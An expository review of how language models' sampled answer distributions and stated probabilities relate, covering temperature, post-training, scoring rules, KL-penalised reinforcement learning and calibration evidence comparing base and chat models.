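# Stated and Sampled Uncertainty in Post-Trained Language Models

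## What are a model's sampled and stated distributions, and when is each calibrated?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a program generates writing by drawing one piece after another from these predictions. Because the draws are random, the model can give different answers to the same question, and the variety of its answers is one sign of its uncertainty. A user can also ask the model to state its uncertainty, and it will write down probabilities.

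A model's sampled and stated distributions often disagree, especially in chat assistants. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant tends to make its answers less varied, sometimes so much that it gives the same answer on every call. The assistant may still state a spread of probabilities when a user asks for one. Researchers want to know whether these stated probabilities are accurate, and whether they contain any information about the model itself.

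### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" as the next token. A program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the token after it, and the process repeats for each token in the answer.

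The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with three candidates to follow "The dog chased". Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

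The program divides the scores by a number called the temperature before it applies softmax. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at 2 it falls to 0.50. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that temperature is typically a setting for using a model and plays no part in training it. A user can therefore raise it to try to get more variety, but this only shrinks the gaps between scores. If the top token leads by 10 points, the runner-up still gets less than 1% at temperature 2.

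### From base model to chat model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web, so it continues a question as a web page might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar.

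Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns "to imitate example dialogues" (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on pairs of prompts and good responses.

Preference optimisation comes next. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model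 with a fixed, rule-based check, such as whether the final number in a maths solution is right.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline from end to end. The team pretrained its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), and then on long documents. Post-training consisted of SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the largest model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The team released the checkpoints between stages, and such releases let researchers see at which stage a model's answers narrow. The midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model has therefore already been trained on some post-training material, so the contrast between base and chat models is less clean than the names suggest.

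### The sampled distribution

A model's sampled distribution is the share of each distinct answer when someone asks it the same question many times. The word "distinct" needs care, because a model's probabilities attach to strings of tokens and one answer can take many forms. Suppose that a model, asked for the main city of France, produces "Paris" with probability 0.45, "It's Paris" with 0.20 and "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.10. No single string reaches one half, yet the probability of the answer Paris is 0.75. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this as a sum. If *x* is the question, *z* a possible response and *g* a rule that assigns every response to the answer it expresses, the probability of answer *k* is

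$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\, g(z) = k} p(z \mid x).$$

Nobody can list all the strings in this sum, so researchers estimate it. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses at temperature 1, have a strong language model reduce each to a short standard answer, and count how often each answer occurs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a looser rule, the share of sampled responses that do not contradict a given answer. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" agree under either rule if the question asks for a year. "Some time in the sixties" contradicts neither 1961 nor 1965, so the looser rule counts it toward both, while the first rule may not.

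Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this trouble. If the whole response is one letter, the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D are the sampled distribution, and one call is enough to read them.

For open questions, the count has sampling error. If an answer's true share is 70%, its share of 200 calls will typically be within about three percentage points of that. The distribution also depends on the prompt and temperature, and rewording the question can change it.

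### The stated distribution

A stated distribution is a set of probabilities over possible answers that the model writes out in a single response. Stated confidence is the simpler case in which the model gives only the probability that its own answer is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced this as "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a line such as "Confidence: 61%".

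*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger et al., 2025) compares four responses to the question about the main city of France. The greedy answer is just "Paris". One can attach a probability of 75% to it, or have the model write that it is very sure. The most detailed response gives Paris 75% and names Toulouse and Marseille as the alternatives, and it is the only one that shows which answers might account for the other 25%.

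Most experiments have models state their confidence as a number because words like "possible" are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood that word to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

A model's stated probability need not match the probabilities that produced its answer. The model generates "70%" as it generates any other text, because training made those tokens likely at that point, and a second call may produce "65%". Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without the number reflecting anything about the model itself. Good calibration is therefore not enough to show that a stated probability is a report on the model.

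### Four things a distribution can be about

Whether a distribution is correct depends on what it is supposed to describe. Experiments in this field use at least four different targets, often all called "uncertainty".

| Target | Example | Correct stated distribution | Correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distribution given in the prompt | "Answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%" | 70/30 | A in about 70 of 100 calls |
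| A population in the world | Answers to an opinion survey | The shares among the people surveyed | One simulated person per call, in the same shares |
| One true answer | A trivia question | Probabilities that match how often such answers are right | The task requires no spread; always giving the best guess is acceptable |
| The model's own future outputs | "If I asked you this 100 times, what would you answer?" | The sampled distribution, whatever it is | Any |

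When the prompt states a target distribution, one question is enough to test calibration. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a 70/30 target, returned A in all 200 calls. Asked to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. That description is correct, but the model only had to copy the numbers from the prompt, so it is weak evidence that the model knows anything about uncertainty.

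Matching a survey is harder, because the model must have learned in training what share of people give each answer. Jang and colleagues used questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys and compared the model's output with the real respondents' answers. The spread in those answers comes from disagreement between people, so even a perfectly informed model should report it instead of putting all the probability on the majority view.

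A perfectly informed model would put 100% on one answer to a trivia question, so any spread across answers reflects the model's ignorance. Because an answer is either right or wrong, a single question cannot show that 70% was the wrong number. Ulmer and colleagues describe two readings of probability, as the frequency of an event under repetition and as a degree of belief. Degrees of belief about individual facts can be tested only by collecting many of them and comparing them with how often the answers were right.

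The accuracy of a model's report on its own future outputs doesn't depend on facts about the world. Kirchhof and colleagues study this case by testing whether a written summary carries the same information as a batch of the model's own responses. If a model would answer "Toulouse" half the time, a correct report gives Toulouse 50%, even if Toulouse is the wrong answer.

Success on one target does not imply success on another. For example, a model can describe a survey well but be unable to identify which of its trivia answers are wrong.

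### Faithful and calibrated

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. The same test can be applied to the sampled distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues take the most frequent answer to each question and treat its share of the samples as the confidence. When that share is 70%, the answer should be right 70% of the time. This test covers only the most frequent answer, so a model can pass it even if it divides the remaining samples badly among the other answers. The result also holds only for the set of questions tested, and a model calibrated on trivia may be far off on arithmetic.

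Faithfulness compares a model's stated distribution with its own sampled distribution, regardless of which answer is correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same distinction between faithful reports and calibration in the usual sense. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead calls a confidence "faithful" if it leaves little surprise when the correct answer is revealed, so its definition depends on the truth.

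The two aims can be far apart, but they coincide in a simple case. Suppose a model is asked many questions, each with two candidate answers, A and B. The evidence in its training text favours A, and A is right on 70% of the questions. A base model might answer A in 70 of 100 calls. If it also states 70% confidence in A, the statement is faithful because it matches how often the model answers A, and calibrated because it matches how often A is right.

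Now suppose that post-training leaves the evidence unchanged but narrows the answers, so that the chat model says A in 99 of 100 calls. Researchers call this narrowing collapse. A stated confidence of 99% is now faithful, because it matches how often the model answers A, but it is not calibrated, because it implies 990 right answers over 1,000 such questions when only 700 will be right. A stated confidence of 70% would be calibrated, but 29 points lower than the rate at which the model answers A.

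A single answer from the collapsed model is right just under 70% of the time, compared with 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) for the base model. But the collapse removes the information that repeated answers gave about the strength of the evidence.

Researchers disagree about which aim is better. Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness because they consider it achievable. Distinguishing true claims from false ones may be beyond any finite model, but a model's own confidence can in principle be computed from its weights. A faithful "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again. They score a single answer as one minus the gap between the confidence its wording conveys and the confidence found by repeated sampling. In the example, "99%" scores a perfect 1 and "70%" scores 0.71.

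This ranking is backwards for a user who wants to know whether A is true, because post-training made the answer more stable without strengthening the evidence for A. Yona and colleagues list preserving the base model's uncertainty through post-training as an open problem. Their case for faithfulness holds to the extent that the samples are calibrated, since a faithful report of calibrated samples is also calibrated. If the model has collapsed, faithfulness on its own does little to help the user judge whether A is true.

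### How to measure the gaps

Total variation (TV) distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference in probability. In the example, the stated 70/30 and the sampled 99/1 differ by 0.29 on each answer, so the distance is 0.29. TV distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

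Published distances depend on the target distribution and the number of samples. A model that always answers A has collapsed completely, but its distance is 0.30 from a 70/30 target and 0.80 from an even spread over five options. Chance also keeps a perfect sampler from scoring 0 in a finite test. Its distance is about 0.06 after 200 calls on five equally likely options.

Entropy measures the spread of one distribution. It is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the answers, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the 70/30 distribution 0.88 and the 99/1 distribution 0.08, so the collapse in the example removed about nine tenths of the entropy. Entropy does not depend on which answer is most likely, so a model that gives B 70% when it should give A 70% has the right entropy but a TV distance of 0.40 from the correct distribution.

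Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The usual recipe is the one in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\, \bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

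Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 75% and the gap is 0.15. It states 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right, so the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. Researchers choose the number of bins, commonly 10, 15 or 20, and this choice can noticeably change the ECE, so small differences between studies mean little.

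A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a point or bar for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes a reliability diagram for 3,020 responses from a forecasting model named EF-8B. The points lie close to the diagonal for stated probabilities up to 0.5, then drop below it. Answers stated at 0.75 were right 44% of the time, and answers stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time. The ECE was 0.093, much smaller than the 23-point gap at the top, because ECE averages the gaps across all bins. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, had an ECE of 0.044 on the same test.

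Guo and colleagues warn that a plain reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. This matters for collapsed models. If a model gives the same answer in 99 of 100 calls on nearly every question, almost all of its sampled answers fall in the diagram's far-right bin, and the few points elsewhere are based on only a handful of questions.

Neither the diagram nor the ECE shows whether a model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong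 ones.

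## Why does training make a model's samples match its beliefs and then collapse?

Pre-training scores a model on the probability it gave to the text that came next, so the model does best by reproducing the whole distribution of answers. Reinforcement learning scores the quality of the model's own answer, so the model does best by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. The theory behind this difference is older than language models, and part of it comes from weather forecasting.

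### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score began as an attempt to stop forecasters from gaming their grades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters ended up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. He proposed having them state probabilities and grading these by their squared distance from what happened.

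His original version adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the single squared difference defined above. Lower scores are better. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the wet occasions from the dry ones scores 0.42 by saying 30% every time, 0.44 by saying 20%, and 0.60 by saying 0%, which means always naming the more common outcome.

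It takes one line of algebra to show that honesty is optimal for two outcomes. Suppose an event has probability *q* and a forecaster reports *r*. In the single-difference version, the forecaster loses (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not, so the expected loss is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2.$$

The report doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero if *r* = *q* and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the average penalty. If answer A has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty for reporting 0.70 is 0.21. Reporting 0.99 adds 0.29², or 0.084, for a total of about 0.29.

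The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its negative is a loss with expected value −*q* log *r* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *r*). The slope is (*r* − *q*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the minimum is again at *r* = *q*. This loss penalizes overconfidence more than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms and *q* = 0.70, the expected loss is 0.61 for a report of 0.70 and 1.39 for a report of 0.99. If the forecaster reports 1 and the event does not happen, the loss is infinite.

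Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They also give a rigorous version of the statistician Leonard Savage's result that any strictly convex curve *G*(*q*) over the probabilities from 0 to 1 produces a strictly proper score. A forecaster who reports *r* is scored by the tangent to the curve at *r*, using its height at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is the tangent's height at *q*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, so the forecaster does best by reporting *q*. The curve −*q*(1 − *q*) produces the Brier score, and *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*) produces the logarithmic score.

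### What a loss can elicit

A score can also evaluate a report of a single property of a distribution, such as its mean, instead of the whole distribution. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) defines a property as a function that assigns a value to each distribution. A loss elicits the property if reporting that value is the only way to minimise the expected loss. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median.

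Counting mistakes, or zero-one loss, elicits the mode, the single most probable outcome. Under this loss, "one should report the most likely label" (*An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, 2022). *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) similarly describes a worker in an ordinary labelling task, who must pick one category for each image, as reporting the mode of her belief. Lambert and Shoham (2009) give general conditions under which a payment makes truthful answers to a multiple-choice question optimal. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) notes that for discrete outcomes, zero-one loss is essentially the only loss that elicits the mode.

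The mode leaves out how probable the top answer is. Someone who gives A a 51% chance and someone who gives it 99% both answer A.

Scoring the probability of the top answer alone doesn't help. Frongillo and Kash use Osband's condition that if two distributions have the same correct report, every mixture of them must have it too. The probability of the top answer doesn't meet this condition. It is 0.70 for both 70/30 and 30/70, but 0.50 for their even mixture, 50/50. The report must also name the answer. The number is then the probability of one definite event, and the Brier score elicits it.

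### Pre-training minimises the logarithmic score

At each position in the training text, the pre-training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Added up over a string, these losses equal minus the log probability of the whole string. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write the average loss over the data as a sum of two terms:

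$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[\log \pi(y)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

In this formula, *p* is the distribution of the text, π is the model's distribution and *H* is entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. Training cannot change *H*(*p*), so the loss reaches its minimum when π equals *p*.

If 70% of the passages that answer a question say A and 30% say B, the best possible model assigns A a probability of 0.70 and B a probability of 0.30. Sampling from it at temperature 1 will produce A in about 70 of 100 calls.

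The training text shows one continuation at a time, without these probabilities, and one continuation is enough to compute the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery cite Bernardo's proof that, under some regularity conditions, this is essentially the only proper score that depends just on the probability given to what happened.

"Beliefs" is shorthand for the model's probabilities, which follow what people write, so a popular misconception can have a high probability. Real models fall short of the optimum, but Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration assumes only that a base model's loss can't easily be reduced further.

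SFT uses the same loss, but trains the model to match a set of example responses. If the set has one response for each prompt, a model that fitted it perfectly would give that response every time. Answers can therefore start to narrow in SFT, even though the loss is a strictly proper score.

### Why a reward for right answers favours one answer

In reinforcement learning the model produces an answer and receives a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Take again the questions on which A is right 70% of the time. Each question has a definite answer. But if the model cannot tell these questions apart, only the average reward over all of them matters, and that is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A model that answers A with probability *p* earns

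$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

on average. This is a straight line that rises with *p*, so the best *p* is 1. The table compares this reward with the two proper scores.

| Probability given to A | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected reward for sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
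| 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

Both losses are lowest at 0.70, while the reward keeps rising to the end of the table. The reward, in the last column, is what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which grades a forecast by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. They show that this score is improper and that it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the most likely outcomes. Developers who reward single sampled answers for being right are in effect applying the linear score to the model's sampled distribution.

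The same is true of other rewards, including a reward model's score. The expected reward is the average of the rewards for all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of those rewards. Unless several responses tie for the highest reward, a model that maximizes expected reward always produces the same response.

### The effect of a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

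$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, take the solution from the paper that introduced DPO:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Put this in place of *r* in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel and leave

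$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

In the 70/30 example, suppose the rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and β is 0.1. The reference model favours A by 7 to 3. The rewards multiply these odds by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, so the new odds are about 127 to 1. The model now answers A 99.2% of the time and B 0.8%. A stronger penalty preserves more of the spread. With β at 1, the model answers A 78% of the time and B 22%.

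In theory, stronger beliefs still produce larger shares, so some information about the strength of the evidence remains. With β at 0.1, a 60/40 belief gives A about 91.7% of samples, and an 80/20 belief gives it about 99.94%. But 70/30 and 80/20 beliefs would be hard to tell apart by sampling. In 200 calls, B would turn up once or twice in the first case and probably never in the second.

The form of the KL penalty also affects the result. Huang and colleagues analyse a single training update with the two distributions in the KL term swapped, which increases the penalty for dropping an answer altogether. With the same rewards and β, their formula changes a 70/30 split to about 94/6, though repeated updates would push it further.

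Under both formulas, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If raters liked all decent jokes about coffee equally, RLHF would preserve the reference model's variety of decent jokes. But chat models tend to repeat the same joke, so a reward for quality cannot fully explain the loss of variety.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues propose that the raters are responsible. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share this tendency, they will favour familiar wording even between responses of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

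$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

plus a noise term that cancels later. The base model's log probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to it. Substituting this reward into the solution for the KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

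If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so among responses of equal quality, common ones become more common and rare ones rarer, much as they do at a low temperature.

The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When a response was one standard deviation more typical, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness score were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave lower estimates of 0.46 to 0.49.

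In four other preference datasets, tested with five smaller base models, the preferred response was the more probable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

With α at 0.57 and an illustrative β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Raising the probabilities in a 70/30 split to this power and rescaling gives 99.7/0.3. Familiarity alone would then cause an almost total collapse, even if the two answers were equally good.

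However, this calculation probably overstates the effect for long responses. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the exponent in their formula applies to the probability of the whole response. The two are equivalent for a one-token answer, but for a 100-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total log probability. The exponent then drops from 6.7 to 1.06, which would move 70/30 only to 71/29. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that typical responses get higher ratings, but it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to cause collapse.

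It is also unclear how much of the preference is a bias. Even in pairs matched on correctness, one response can be clearer or better organised than the other, and well-organised text may be both more probable and more helpful.

### Entropy loss without raters

RLVR replaces the raters with a fixed check of the answer, so typicality bias cannot enter through the reward, but models still lose entropy.

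In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) on 8,000 problems with each of six RLVR algorithms. The range of correct solution strategies narrowed to some extent in every trained model for which they could report a result. They also summarise earlier work by Yue and colleagues, who found that RLVR mainly makes a model quicker to find solutions its base model could already reach. With many attempts allowed, the trained model may even solve fewer problems than the base model.

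A formula from Cui and colleagues, which Yu, Li and Wu tested, describes how this happens at the level of single tokens. Each training update changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. To a first approximation, entropy falls by the covariance between a token's log probability and the change in its score. The distribution therefore narrows if updates mostly raise the scores of tokens that were already likely or lower the scores of tokens that were already unlikely. Excluding failed training runs, the formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between one checkpoint and the next in 95.5% of cases. It doesn't show whether the model lost anything useful when its distribution narrowed.

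A model loses some of its entropy in training because it gets more answers right. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into three parts: uncertainty about whether the response will be right, variety among right responses, and variety among wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, always with the same response, and spreads its errors evenly over eight wrong responses. Its entropy is 2.5 bits. If training raises its accuracy to 90% and changes nothing else, its entropy falls by more than two thirds, to 0.77 bits.

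Yu and colleagues found that token entropy was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones, but that total entropy predicted performance poorly. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. They trained each model only once per algorithm, so small differences between the algorithms may be due to chance.

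Random noise can also reduce variety, even when training favors no answer. Huang and colleagues study a procedure in which a model repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on all of them equally. In a simplified version, a model starts with a 70% probability of answering A and 30% of answering B. Each round draws ten answers from the model and sets its probabilities to their shares in that sample. The expected share of A stays at 70%, but the actual share drifts from round to round. Once all ten answers are the same, the other answer can never come back. About 70% of runs end with only A, and about 30% with only B.

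Real training takes smaller steps, and Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy still falls in that case, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function along each update. They argue that the same noise contributes to entropy loss in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, standard methods for reducing the noise slowed the loss of entropy, and the models reached similar rewards on the training set.

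Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as more fundamental than such algorithmic causes, because it would narrow a model's answers even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. Their formula implies this, but it also implies that answers can collapse without any bias. With α at zero, rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 turn a 70/30 split into 99.2/0.8. A reward for accuracy is therefore enough to explain the collapse on questions with one right answer. Typicality bias is more useful as an explanation in open-ended tasks such as writing jokes, where many responses are about equally good. Even there, the collapse could also come from noise in training, or from using a single reward model, which cannot represent people with different tastes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this last objection to Chakraborty and colleagues.

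### One string can describe a spread

All these mechanisms concentrate probability on a few strings, but a string can itself contain probabilities. If a model answers every request for a forecast with "A 70%, B 30%", its output never varies, but the text still assigns probability to both A and B.

Zhang and colleagues base their prompting method on a proof of this point. They assume a model so collapsed that it gives one fixed response to each prompt. A prompt for a single answer then returns the base model's most probable answer. A prompt for a list returns several answers, but picking from the list at random gives each one the same probability. A prompt for answers with probabilities does better, because a user can draw each answer with its stated probability. If the stated probabilities match the base model's, the draws reproduce the base model's distribution. If each stated probability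 is off by at most some amount, each recovered probability is off by at most the same amount.

The proof shows that a single response can contain the correct probabilities. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model will write them, because their construction sets the written probabilities equal to the base model's.

None of the training described so far guarantees that a model's stated confidence reflects its uncertainty. Pre-training treats the number only as text to predict, so the model learns what people tend to write there. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the number, and raters may prefer a number that sounds confident. The stated number can also collapse, just as the answer can. Suppose a base model would write "90%" in 40% of calls, "70%" in 35% and "50%" in 25%. If post-training sharpens this distribution, the chat model will write "90%" nearly every time, regardless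 of the evidence for its answer.

The outcome is different if the reward depends on the accuracy of the stated confidence. Suppose a model answers A, states its confidence, and receives minus the Brier loss as its reward. On questions where A is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average reward of −0.21, and stating 99% gives −0.29. The best policy still produces a single string every time, but that string contains the calibrated confidence.

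## Are the samples of base models better calibrated than those of chat models?

If the theory of training objectives is correct, a base model should give its most common answer about as often as that answer is right, and a chat model should repeat its answers more than its accuracy justifies. Most experiments since 2022 have found this pattern. But the result depends on how researchers measure confidence, and it does not hold when a model reasons before it answers.

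### Multiple-choice tests

The early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the option letters are the sampled distribution. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on several sets of questions, including MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. To be well calibrated, the model had to see the lettered options before choosing, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

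In a brief side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a chat model that Anthropic had trained from the same base models with RLHF. Its calibration seemed very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three tests. Raising the temperature can do this if training has mainly sharpened the distribution. For example, if RLHF raised every probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled, a 70/30 split would become 89/11, and a temperature of 2.5 would restore it exactly. But no temperature can change which answer is most likely, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that this method cannot repair.

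OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, a pair of reliability diagrams showing GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI describes the base model as highly calibrated and reports that post-training hurt calibration significantly. The model's confidence changed without a matching change in its knowledge, since the base and chat versions averaged about the same accuracy on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams.

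Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU. Chat models normally receive their prompts in a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, so earlier comparisons had mixed the effect of the training with that of the template. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each chat model both with the base model's plain prompt and with the template. The table gives the ECE, computed from the probabilities of all four options.

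| Model | Base model | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

The base model was better calibrated in all six pairs, and about five sixths of the average increase in ECE came from the training rather than the template. The increase ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model. The chat models were more accurate than their base models, by about 5 percentage points on average with the template, but their confidence increased more than their accuracy.

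### Why a base model should be calibrated on open questions

Base models' good calibration on multiple-choice tests is not very surprising, since the answer is a single token and pre-training scores the probability of every token. Their calibration on open-ended questions is harder to explain. The probability of the answer Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of writing it, and nothing in pre-training computes this sum or compares it with the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a three-step explanation.

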